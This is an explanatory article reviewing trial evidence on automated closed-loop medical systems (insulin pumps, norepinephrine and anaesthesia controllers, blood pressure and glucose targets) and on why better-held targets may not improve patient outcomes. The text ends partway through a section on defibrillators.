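A nurse cannot take back a dose of insulin, whereas they can turn down excess oxygen and see the reading fall within minutes. Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose (blood sugar) out of the blood and into muscle and other tissue. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none of it, while in type 2 diabetes the body responds weakly to insulin and often makes too little. Too little insulin lets glucose climb, and the blood can become dangerously acidic within a day or so (diabetic ketoacidosis), especially in type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers glucose and leaves the brain short of fuel, and a large overdose can cause confusion, seizures and death within hours.

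The right insulin dose keeps changing because meals raise glucose, infections and surgery make insulin less effective, and steroid drugs such as prednisolone can weaken it much further. A patient who gets the lunchtime dose and then can't eat lunch may have dangerously low glucose by the end of the afternoon. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) lists poor meal intake, kidney injury and insulin doses that don't keep up with changes in steroid treatment among the risks for hospital patients. Staff on ordinary wards typically check glucose with a finger-prick test three to five times a day.

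Liarakos, Wilmot and colleagues report in *Automated insulin delivery systems in hospitals* that low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) affects about 3.5% of patients outside intensive care and 10% of those in it. Fear of causing it often stops staff from treating high glucose more aggressively. Irl Hirsch, a diabetes specialist at the University of Washington, says in *Experts to discuss AIDING results for automated insulin delivery in the hospital* (ADA Meeting News, 2026) that hospital insulin treatment was poor in the late 1980s and has not improved since. He blames patchy knowledge of diabetes and ward routines that delay doses.

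### One cycle of an automated pump

In an automated insulin system, the sensor sits under the skin and the pump delivers insulin through a short tube. The Omnipod 5 is a pump that sticks to the skin. Every five minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, the system takes a sensor reading, forecasts glucose over the next 60 minutes and delivers a very small dose if the forecast shows that one is needed. It bases the background rate on how much insulin the wearer has needed in recent days.

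An invented example shows why the forecast has to include insulin that is still active. An hour after lunch, the wearer's glucose is 220 mg/dL and the target is 120. The wearer took 4 units with the meal, and about 2.5 of them are still active. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so the active insulin will lower it by about 100. The food still being digested will raise it by perhaps 40. Glucose is therefore heading for about 160, and one more unit would bring it to 120. Someone who looked only at the current reading would see a gap of 100, inject 2.5 units and push glucose down to about 60.

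The pump also delivers that extra unit gradually. Each dose is limited to a fraction of a unit, and the cycle starts again five minutes later. If the glucose forecast drops too low, the pump reduces or stops its background delivery. Early versions could do little more than stop delivery. According to *Technology in the management of type 2 diabetes*, the first automatic pumps did so when glucose crossed a low threshold, and later ones when they predicted that it would. The first hybrid closed loop reached the US market in 2017, for type 1 diabetes.

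Caregivers who inject insulin with a syringe need a cruder way to avoid overlapping doses. Olsen and colleagues advise them to leave more than three hours between corrections with rapid-acting insulin. That is sensible for injections, but if the first correction was too small, the patient's glucose stays high for hours. A pump that continuously estimates how much insulin is still active can give a little more during that time.

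With a hybrid system, the user still has to estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and start the meal dose, preferably before eating, because food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. Someone also has to choose the target, which on the Omnipod 5 runs from 110 to 150 mg/dL, and switch on a more cautious mode when glucose is likely to fall, as *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New-Onset Type 1 Diabetes* explains. Sensors and pumps also have to be replaced. Some of this work is getting easier. MiniMed (2026), a US pump manufacturer, sells systems that can add insulin when the user forgets a meal dose or underestimates it. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, point out that participants in most type 2 trials had to enter only a rough meal size.

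### Measuring, warning and acting

Automated insulin delivery replaces finger-stick tests with a sensor, sounds alarms and changes the dose. A trial that introduces all three together cannot show which one helped, but hospital researchers have also tested them more or less separately.

A sensor by itself seems to help a little. Olsen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of six hospital trials with 979 participants, in which sensors raised time in range (70–180 mg/dL) by about 7 percentage points compared with finger-stick tests. Two later trials found no significant benefit. A third, DIATEC, found a gain of about 15 points, but its staff also followed a written protocol for setting insulin doses from sensor readings. *Glycemic Levels and Insulin Use Daily and During Hospital Shifts* reports that diabetes teams advised on both groups in DIATEC, but saw live readings and received alarms only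 for the sensor group. The protocol may well account for much of the difference between DIATEC and the two trials that found no significant benefit.

*Threshold and Predictive Alerts of Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Glycemic Control* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what alerts add to glucose sensors. All 533 adults in the trial, on the diabetes wards of a single hospital, wore sensors. The researchers randomly assigned them to no alerts, threshold alerts (which sound when glucose is already too high or too low), or threshold alerts plus predictive ones (which sound when it is heading that way). Time in range was 71.2% without alerts and 75.1% with threshold alerts, an adjusted difference of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 7.8), or just under an hour a day. All of the improvement came from less time with high glucose.

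Predictive alerts added no measurable benefit. Patients who had both kinds of alert did not do significantly better than those who had none, which weakens the evidence that threshold alerts help. The extra alarms may have worn the nurses down, or the benefit of threshold alerts may be close to the bottom of that interval.

The AIDING trial tested automated insulin delivery in hospital. Emory University's *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients with Dysglycemia AIDING Randomized Controlled Trial* describes the design, which compared two groups of adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes on general medical and surgical wards. One group used an Omnipod 5 pump with a starting target of 120 mg/dL, and the other had several insulin injections a day. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports the results, presented that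 June. Patients on the pump spent 67.7% of the time in range, against 40.8% with injections, a gain of about six and a half hours a day. Their mean glucose was 163.7 mg/dL, against 197.6 with injections. The two groups had similar numbers of low-glucose events, and nobody developed diabetic ketoacidosis.

Every patient in both groups wore the same type of sensor. Staff checked the sensors against blood tests twice a day and set the low-glucose alarm at 80 mg/dL for everyone, so better measurement can't explain the 27-point gap. Nurses for the injection group had the sensor readings but could act on them only by giving another injection, whereas the pump could change its insulin delivery every five minutes, including at night.

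Other differences between the groups may have contributed. The study team set the insulin regimens in the automated group, while the patients' own doctors and the hospital's diabetes consultants set them in the injection group, so some of the gain could reflect the study team's skill and attention. A pump also delivers insulin differently from a syringe, even without an algorithm. And the high-glucose alarm sounded only after an hour above 300 mg/dL, so a patient could spend all day at 280 without setting it off. Olsen and colleagues recommend a threshold of 250. An earlier alarm would probably have helped the injection group somewhat, but Wang and colleagues' result suggests that it would have closed only a small part of the gap.

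The patients in AIDING were also unusually hard to treat. They included people with type 1 diabetes or advanced kidney disease and people taking steroids, groups that many earlier trials excluded. Francisco Pasquel, one of the investigators, says in ADA Meeting News that the benefit was consistent across these groups. He also says that researchers have yet to test whether better glucose control leads to fewer complications and a faster recovery.

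The pooled hospital evidence has the same gap. Liarakos and colleagues searched for trials in March 2026, before AIDING reported. In the five trials they found outside intensive care, with 300 patients in total, automated delivery raised time in range by 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.7 to 28.5). Their range was slightly narrower, at 100–180 mg/dL. They could not pool the three trials from intensive care, where doctors have long disputed how tightly to control glucose. Few of the trials reported patient outcomes. Even low glucose is hard to study in 300 patients, because only about ten would have any at the 3.5% rate that Liarakos and colleagues give for ordinary wards.

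### Type 2 diabetes outside hospital

Trials at home last long enough to measure HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It is still a stand-in measure, but it is better established than time in range because doctors have used it for decades to predict damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) reported the largest randomised trial in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. They gave sensors to all 319 participants and automated pumps to two-thirds of them. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 8.2% to 7.3% with the pump and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 0.8). One person, in the automated group, had a severe low. Kitsios and Trakatelli add that people on the pump gained 2.4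 kg on average, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group.

The improvement in the comparison group matters for judging other devices. In October 2026 the FDA cleared the twiist system for type 2 diabetes after a trial of 307 adults. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that their HbA1c fell by 0.7 points. The trial had no comparison group, so part of the fall might have happened with only a sensor and the extra attention that comes with being in a study.

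The home trials differ in what they gave the comparison group:

| Participants | Comparison treatment | Gain in time in range with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 319 adults | Usual insulin, with a sensor | 14 points |
| 17 adults already using pumps | The pump without automation, with a sensor | 15 points |
| 26 adults with high HbA1c | Usual insulin, sensor readings hidden | 35 points |
| 26 adults on dialysis | Usual insulin, sensor readings hidden | 15 points |

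The trial of 17 pump users summarised by Kitsios and Trakatelli comes closest to isolating the algorithm's effect, because participants had a pump and a sensor in both periods. The trial is tiny, but its result suggests that switching from syringes to pumps doesn't fully explain the gain in AIDING. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports the 35-point gain. HbA1c in that trial was 7.3% after eight weeks of automated delivery and 8.7% after eight weeks of usual treatment. Hidden sensor readings may have enlarged this gain, as may the participants' poor control at the start, which left more room to improve.

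Automation may matter most to people who rely on others for their injections. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a 12-week trial of 30 people who needed residential care and had a mean age of 69. Time in range rose from 34% to 63% with an automated pump. The adjusted gain over injections was 27 percentage points, with a wide interval from 15 to 40.

Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 participants, half of them hospital trials. Time in range rose by 22 points, and HbA1c, which only three trials measured, fell by 0.8. Adverse events of all kinds were 61% more common with automation, though many were probably minor equipment problems, such as sore skin under the tube. Ali and colleagues also conclude that automation does not increase serious adverse events, but their data can't support that.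 The estimate for serious events was also 61% more with automation, with an interval from 17% fewer to about three times as many.

### The severe low in the dialysis trial

People on dialysis are among the hardest to dose with insulin, because failing kidneys clear it slowly and dialysis itself shifts glucose. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* (Boughton, Tripyla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 26 people on dialysis spent 20 days on a closed loop and 20 days on their usual insulin, in random order. The system recalculated the insulin delivery rate every 8 to 12 minutes without any information about meals. Participants' glucose was between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with the closed loop and 37.7% with their usual insulin. Time with low glucose was very short in both periods, and slightly shorter with the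 closed loop.

The only episode of severe low blood sugar in either treatment period came during the closed-loop period, but the system had been off for more than 24 hours, so the algorithm did not cause it. Participants used the system 93% of the time. For a clinic deciding whether to adopt it, the other 7% is also part of the treatment, and someone needs a plan for those hours. One event is too few to estimate reliably how often this would happen.

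The closed loop also needed time to adapt to each person. Time in range rose from 36% on the first day to over 60% by the twentieth, and many hospital patients would go home before such an algorithm performed at its best. Staff also chose cautious glucose targets, with a median of 131 mg/dL compared with the default of 104. Participants with lower targets spent more time in range and did not have more low glucose, so some of that caution may have been unnecessary.

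### Doing without meal announcements

Boughton's and Daly's trials used fully automatic systems in type 2 diabetes, which is an easier test than type 1 because many people with type 2 still make some insulin to soften the rise in glucose after a meal. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, trained 73 adults with type 1 diabetes on an open-source system for 12 weeks, then asked half of them to stop announcing meals. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval extending to a loss of 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half a day.

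Skipping meal announcements reduced time in range more with MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm. Bellini reports that 24 adults spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they chose which meals to announce. These participants already had excellent control. People who announce meals reliably and accurately have more to lose by stopping than people who often forget or guess badly, which might explain why Wilkinson and colleagues found a smaller difference. Nobody has yet tested Vivera in people with poorer control.

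Exercise remains difficult because a pump that delivers only insulin can stop delivery but cannot raise glucose. Type 1 Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises a 2025 trial of another fully automatic system. The system increased time in range by 6 points compared with participants' usual pumps, mostly by reducing high glucose at night. But in 82 supervised exercise sessions, participants had to stop 16 times to treat low glucose.

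In October 2026 a group led by the charity Breakthrough T1D published criteria for calling a system fully closed-loop in type 1 diabetes. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, the system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and users must spend less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. To reach the lowest of the three main classes, users must also spend more than half the time between 70 and 140 mg/dL, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range. By that conversion, Vivera without announcements would just meet the glucose criteria, and the system in Wilkinson and colleagues' trial would fall short. The criteria also require evidence that users' quality of life improves, which the Vivera trial did not measure.

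MiniMed still described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational in November 2026. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, is running a randomised trial of a fully automatic system in up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes and hopes to launch it in 2028. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier study of 24 people, the final version of the system kept glucose in range 68% of the time with no meal doses. Insulet also intends to remove the settings that clinicians must now enter at the start, partly so that family doctors can prescribe the system. Isaacs expects clinicians to still have plenty of work, including matching people to systems and teaching them to recognise when the tube under the skin has stopped delivering insulin.

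## Blood pressure and anaesthesia, and why a better-held target may not help

General anaesthetics relax the blood vessels, so blood pressure often falls during surgery and the organs may get too little blood. Anaesthetists watch mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, and usually try to keep it above 65 mmHg. When it drops, they often give norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the vessels. Norepinephrine acts within a minute or two and wears off quickly, so a controller can measure the effect of one dose before setting the next, which it cannot do with insulin.

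AIDING did not establish whether steadier glucose helps hospital patients recover. Blood pressure research is more likely to show whether holding a target more closely helps patients, because researchers have tested the target itself in thousands of patients and have also run small trials of machines that hold it.

### Automatic norepinephrine

*Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* reports a trial of 30 patients having abdominal surgery. A closed loop adjusted the norepinephrine pump for half of them, and staff adjusted it for the rest. Blood pressure was more than 10% below the patient's own baseline for a median of 1.6% of the operation with the closed loop and 15.4% with manual control. In a similar trial of 38 patients, the figures were 1.2% and 21.5%. The closed loop in that trial changed the pump's rate more than 1,000 times per operation, while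 staff changed it about 15 times.

The gap is smaller if low pressure is defined as below 65 mmHg, the level that worries anaesthetists most. In the 30-person trial, patients spent 0.2% of the operation below that level with the closed loop and 4.5% with manual control, or about 20 seconds and eight minutes of a three-hour operation. The closed loop removed nearly all of this more serious low pressure, but there was little of it even with manual control.

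*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials, including these two. Closed-loop systems increased the share of time that pressure stayed in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47). But the six trials had only 215 patients in total, and several lasted just two to four hours. The confidence interval for major complications ran from 85% fewer with automation to more than three times as many. An overlapping group of researchers, some of whom had developed the controllers, ran five of the six trials, so other hospitals may not get such good control.

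### Depth of anaesthesia

Machines can also control how deeply unconscious a patient is. The usual guide is the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60, because a patient well above that range may wake up and one below it is probably getting more drug than the operation requires.

Felippe and colleagues pooled 17 trials of automatic anaesthesia with 1,898 patients. Eichhorn's (2026) *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* reports that automation kept the index within 10 units of its target for 17.6 percentage points more of the time. Patients also came off the ventilator sooner. Nearly all of the improvement came from patients spending less time too deeply anaesthetised. That time fell by 17.2 points, according to Medical Dialogues'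 *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, while time too lightly anaesthetised did not change. As with oxygen, staff seem to guard mainly against the more alarming error, which here is giving too little drug, because the patient may then remember the operation. A patient given slightly too much appears to be sleeping peacefully.

Some older patients have trouble with memory and concentration after surgery, and very deep anaesthesia is one suspected cause. *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion* (Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2018) describes the POCD-ELA trial, which tested whether automation could help by preventing excessive depth and reducing the dose. *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion* (2021) reports that the index of anaesthetic depth was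 in range for 84% of the time with the closed loop and 74% with manual control, and that closed-loop patients received less anaesthetic. Within three days of surgery, 18 of 143 patients in the automated group (13%) and 10 of 61 in the manual group (16%) had clearly worse scores on at least three cognitive tests. The risk ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.57, so automation might do anything from preventing more than half of these problems to increasing them by more than half.

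A smaller trial that also tested patients' thinking after surgery gave a more hopeful but fragile result. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) randomised 90 patients aged 60 or over to manual care or to three simultaneous closed loops for anaesthetic drugs, fluids and ventilation. A week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and had not changed in the automated group. The difference was statistically significant and remained at three months.

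The difference in cognitive scores between the groups shrank to 0.7 points (interval −0.2 to 1.6) when Joosten and colleagues adjusted for each patient's score before surgery. This adjustment matters because patients who happen to score unusually well on the first test tend to score worse on the next, whatever happens in the operating theatre. The other cognitive tests and the questionnaires on recovery and quality of life showed no difference. Three of the investigators managed every patient in the automated group, while colleagues outside the study managed the rest, so some of the difference could be due to the anaesthetists. Even if the effect is real, we can't tell which of the three controllers produced it.

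### Trials of the blood pressure target

In a trial of blood pressure targets, staff adjust the drugs in both groups, aiming for a different pressure in each. If patients do no better when staff prevent low pressure, a machine that prevents it is unlikely to help them much either.

Two such trials appeared in JAMA in October 2025. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* describes one of them, IMPROVE-multi, which randomised 1,142 higher-risk patients having major abdominal surgery at 15 German hospitals. Anaesthetists set individual targets for one group, based on each patient's average pressure during sleep before the operation, and kept everyone in the other group at 65 mmHg or above. Within a week, 33.5% of the patients with individual targets had died or had a cardiac arrest, kidney injury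 or heart damage, compared with 30.5% of the others. The risk ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.30, so individual targets are unlikely to reduce the risk by more than about 7%. This is fairly strong evidence against setting targets this way.

PRETREAT enrolled a broader group of patients at two Dutch hospitals and set the minimum pressure at 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, with higher targets for patients more likely to develop low pressure. Veelo reports in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* that the trial stopped after 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients because it was very unlikely to show a benefit. Six months after surgery, the mean disability score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 17.7 with the higher targets and 18.2 with usual care. The interval around this 0.5-point difference ran from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse with the higher targets.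 The team had decided beforehand that patients would notice only a difference of at least 5 points.

PRETREAT did reduce patients' exposure to low blood pressure. Critical Care Reviews reports that the average fell from 70.6 to 28.5 mmHg-minutes, a measure that multiplies the depth below 65 mmHg by the time spent there. This is equivalent to going from 14 minutes at 60 mmHg to just under six. However, 29% of patients had no disability score at six months, and few patients in either group had serious harm. About 2% had kidney injury and fewer than 1 in 300 died. In the high-risk group, the difference in disability was 1.8 points in favour of higher targets, and the interval just includes a benefit of 5 points.

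A trial in China reduced low blood pressure about as much as the closed loop did in the 30-patient trial. Zhao, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *Intensive vs conventional intraoperative blood pressure management on cardiovascular events*, compared a minimum of 80 mmHg with a conventional one of about 65 in 1,477 patients. The median time below 65 was one minute with the higher minimum and eight with the conventional one. Heart problems, strokes and deaths were about equally common in the two groups, at 14.5% and 13.6% respectively.

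HISTAP, an Italian trial published in 2026, is the main exception. It enrolled patients aged 60 or over who had treated high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor. Their organs may have adapted to high pressure and may need a higher pressure than other people's. Critical Care Reviews reports that 38.1% of patients with a target of at least 80 mmHg died or had a major complication, compared with 48.9% of those with a target of at least 65. Most of the difference was in mild and moderate kidney injury. Severe kidney injury, heart complications and deaths were no less common with the higher target, and patients in that group received more norepinephrine and blood transfusions.

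HISTAP and the Chinese trial conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues did not count kidney injury in their main outcome, and HISTAP found no benefit for the heart. A higher pressure may protect the kidneys of some patients without preventing heart attacks. *Effect of individualised versus routine intraoperative blood pressure management* (2026), which pooled ten trials with 5,842 patients, is consistent with this. Kidney injury was 17% less common with individual targets, but the interval ranged from 35% less to 7% more. The estimated probability of some protection was 91%, but the probability of a reduction larger than 20% was only 39%.

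Delirium, or sudden confusion after surgery, was about half as common with individual targets in that analysis. ReachMD reports that a larger analysis, of 15 trials and 15,603 patients, also found less delirium, but that the evidence was too weak for a firm conclusion. However, *Preoperative Blood Pressure Strategies Yield Similar Postoperative Cognitive Results* (Gotkine, 2025) reports similar rates of delirium and cognitive decline in a trial of 2,603 patients already taking blood pressure drugs, whether doctors concentrated on avoiding low pressure or high pressure. *The effect of personalized perioperative blood pressure management* (2025) found no evident difference in the brain's oxygen supply between personal and routine targets. Such a difference would have made a reduction in delirium easier to explain.

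### A warning before pressure falls

The Hypotension Prediction Index prompts anaesthetists to act before blood pressure falls too low. Its machine-learning software analyses the shape of each arterial pressure wave and scores the risk that pressure will soon fall below 65 mmHg. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) compared it with standard care in 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 of them in Spain. When the score passed 80, anaesthetists used a chart to decide whether to give fluid or a drug. Moderate or severe kidney injury affected 6.1% of patients in the index group and 7.0% of those given standard care, a ratio of 0.89 with an interval from 0.54 to 1.49.

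The team did not record blood pressure during the operations, so nobody knows whether the alerts reduced low blood pressure in this trial. The team also did not record how closely anaesthetists followed the chart, but the alerts probably changed treatment, because more patients in the index group received drugs to support their circulation (89% against 77%). Patients in the comparison group also had good care, and nearly half had monitors that measured the heart's output.

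*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pools trials of the index. Patients managed with it spent about 20 minutes less below 65 mmHg, and their rate of kidney injury was not significantly different. These two results come mostly from different patients, so the analysis can't show that 20 fewer minutes of low pressure failed to protect the kidneys. The pressure data cover 617 patients in seven smaller trials, while 917 of the 1,310 patients in the kidney analysis come from the 28-hospital trial.

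### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Intensive care doctors have already had a similar argument about blood sugar. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues in Leuven, Belgium, reported fewer deaths among surgical patients when nurses held glucose at 80–110 mg/dL, and many hospitals adopted the practice. The NICE-SUGAR investigators then tested a nearly identical range in about 6,100 patients. Their paper, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (2009), reported that 27.5% of patients with tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those whose target was 180 mg/dL or below. Severe low glucose affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group.

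A supporter of automation could blame those deaths on poor dosing. Gunst and colleagues' TGC-fast trial, reported in *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023), partly tested this in 9,230 Belgian patients. For the tight-control group, software calculated each insulin dose and the time of the next blood test, and nurses followed its instructions. The other group received insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. Severe low glucose was rare in both groups, at 1.0% with tight control and 0.7% without it. Both groups needed intensive care for equally long, and 10.5% of patients died within 90 days with tight control, compared with 10.1% without it. Kidney and liver problems appeared somewhat less common with tight control, but these were secondary findings.

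Better dosing may have removed the danger of tight control, but it did not produce the benefit doctors had hoped for. The two trials also fed patients differently. In TGC-fast, nobody received early feeding through a vein, which raises glucose, so even patients without tight control had a typical morning reading of about 140 mg/dL. The software therefore had less high glucose to correct than it would have had in the Leuven patients of 2001.

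### From better control to better recovery

A rough formula connects the quality of control with its value to patients:

benefit to patients ≈ reduction in harmful exposure × harm per unit of exposure

For blood pressure, the exposure might be minutes below 65 mmHg, and the harm might be the extra risk of kidney injury from each minute. Time in range measures only part of this exposure. A machine can greatly increase time in range and still do little for patients if each minute adds little risk, or if most of the out-of-range minutes it prevents would have been harmless.

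One reason is that the target may be wrong, or right for only some patients. The IMPROVE-multi investigators concede, in ACC's account, that no evidence shows a person's pressure during sleep is the best pressure under anaesthesia. The PRETREAT investigators suggest that some patients in each risk group may have benefited while others did not, which would leave little difference on average. A machine makes this problem more important because it holds a poor target as precisely as a good one. Staff often leave a margin above the minimum. Average pressure was 81 mmHg with usual care in PRETREAT and 77 in HISTAP's lower-target group, though staff in both were aiming only to keep it above about 65. A closed-loop system that held patients at exactly 65 could leave them with lower pressure than they have now.

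Manual care may also be good enough already. If a patient spends eight minutes of a long operation slightly below 65 mmHg, the kidneys may cope without lasting damage, in which case preventing those minutes would not help. The same machine could help more in a hospital where patients spend an hour below 65.

A third possibility is that an abnormal reading is a sign of illness but does not itself cause harm. Patients with weak hearts, infections or heavy bleeding have lower pressure and more complications. An observational study will link the two even if the low pressure does no damage, and a drug that corrects the reading does not treat the underlying illness. The same doubt applies to deep anaesthesia, since a frail brain may give a low index at an ordinary dose. The only way to find out is to change the reading in a randomised trial and see whether patients do better.

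The formula also leaves out the harm that treatment can do. Norepinephrine can hide blood loss by keeping pressure up while the organs receive less blood. In PRETREAT, 58% of patients with higher targets received it, compared with 46% with usual care. Harm from the extra drug might therefore offset any benefit of better pressure. Automation need not involve the same trade-off. In the 38-patient trial, the closed loop used over 40% less norepinephrine than staff did, although the pooled trials show no clear difference in dose. Trials of pressure targets could therefore underestimate what automation can do, which is a reason to test it directly but not evidence that it works.

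### How large a trial would have to be

Finally, the benefit may be real but too small for the trial to detect. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have a bad outcome in the two groups. The number 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. The 28-hospital team planned to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%. The formula gives 432 patients per group, or 960 in all after allowing for 10% to drop out. The team's own figure was 958.

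Halving kidney injury was an ambitious aim. *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* gives more typical numbers, from a non-randomised comparison of patients treated with the index and thousands of others from a registry. Median time below 65 mmHg was 9 minutes with the index and 15 minutes without it. About 15% of the registry patients had kidney injury.

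Suppose that every patient in a trial would normally spend 15 minutes below 65 mmHg, and that 15% would have kidney injury. Suppose also that better control shortens this time by six minutes, and that each minute does the same amount of harm. If low pressure causes a third of the injuries, it accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points, or a third of a point per minute. Removing six minutes then lowers the injury rate by 2 points, to 13%. Nobody knows the true share, so the table shows the results for three possible shares.

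| Share of kidney injuries due to low pressure (assumed) | Rate with better control | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | about 900 |
| One-third | 13% | about 9,400 |
| One-tenth | 14.4% | about 109,000 |

A trial the size of the 28-hospital one would be large enough to show a benefit only if low pressure caused every kidney injury. The patients in that trial also had fewer injuries than expected, which made a difference harder to detect. If the observed fall from 7.0% to 6.1% is the true effect, a trial would need roughly 24,000 patients to confirm it.

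A closed loop that removes more low pressure can be tested in a smaller trial. If it cut the 15 minutes of low pressure to one, and low pressure caused a third of the injuries, about 1,600 patients would be enough. That is still more than seven times the number in all six norepinephrine trials combined.

Assuming that every minute of low blood pressure does equal harm could make the benefit of shortening it look too small or too large. Going from 15 minutes to 9 removes all of the damage if the first ten minutes are harmless, but none if damage starts only after 20. Averages also obscure differences between patients, because one who spends an hour at 50 mmHg may have far more to gain than a dozen who each spend five minutes at 63.

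### Which explanation fits which trial

| Trial | Best-fitting explanation | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Six trials of automatic norepinephrine | Too few patients | Whether patients benefit at all |
| Joosten and colleagues; POCD-ELA | Too few patients | Whether avoiding very deep anaesthesia protects thinking |
| IMPROVE-multi | Wrong target, or low pressure mainly a sign of illness | Which of the two |
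| PRETREAT | Usual care already good enough for most of these patients | Whether the high-risk minority gains |
| Hypotension Prediction Index, 28 hospitals | Too few patients | Whether the alerts reduced low pressure |
| NICE-SUGAR | Wrong target | How many of the extra deaths low glucose caused |
| TGC-fast | Looser control already good enough | Whether the kidney and liver benefits are real |

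The conclusion about PRETREAT is the least certain of these. Its result would look the same if low pressure were only a sign of illness rather than a cause of harm, and its patients were too healthy to show which is true. HISTAP is evidence against that explanation holding in general, because raising pressure in a carefully chosen group reduced kidney injury. However, the extra drugs and transfusions make it hard to attribute the reduction to pressure alone.

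The oxygen and ventilation trials divide in a similar way. SAVE-O2 AI and FiO2-C were too small, while manual care in ACTiVE may have left little to improve.

For blood pressure, the most useful next trial would set the same target for all patients and randomise them to have it maintained by a closed loop or by staff. It would enrol people like those in HISTAP, who have kidney injury often enough for a difference to show. No trial of automatic norepinephrine has yet been nearly large enough. Clinical Trials Finder's *The GUARDIAN Trial* lists a study with 6,254 planned patients as recruiting. That study will count strokes, infections, kidney injuries and deaths, but it tests tight blood pressure control, not automation.

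## Defibrillators and chest compression machines

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and the person loses consciousness within about ten seconds. Lasting brain damage begins within minutes. Two kinds of machine treat cardiac arrest. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire running into the heart, and delivers an electric shock when the heartbeat becomes dangerously fast or chaotic. A chest compression machine pushes on the chest in place of a rescuer's hands to keep some blood moving. In large trials, ICDs have reduced deaths, but compression machines have not.

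### From a dangerous rhythm to a shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, quiver without pumping. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast but organised rhythm, and the patient may stay awake. It can stop by itself or turn into fibrillation. A strong shock makes almost all the heart muscle fire at once, which gives the normal rhythm a chance to restart.

An ICD measures the time between heartbeats. The first trigger for treatment is a heart rate above a programmed limit for a programmed time, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. One common setting requires 18 of the last 24 beats to be fast. At 240 beats a minute, a beat arrives every quarter of a second, so detection takes at least 4.5 seconds.

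The device also has to confirm that the fast rhythm comes from the ventricles. Exercise or a disturbance in the heart's upper chambers can also push the rate past the limit, but neither calls for a shock. Software compares the timing and shape of the heart's electrical signals to tell these rhythms apart, largely while the device is still counting beats. For an organised tachycardia, the device can first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small and usually painless pulses. If pacing fails, or the rhythm is chaotic, the battery charges a capacitor, which typically takes 5 to 10 seconds. The device then checks that the dangerous rhythm is still there before delivering a shock that lasts a few thousandths of a second.

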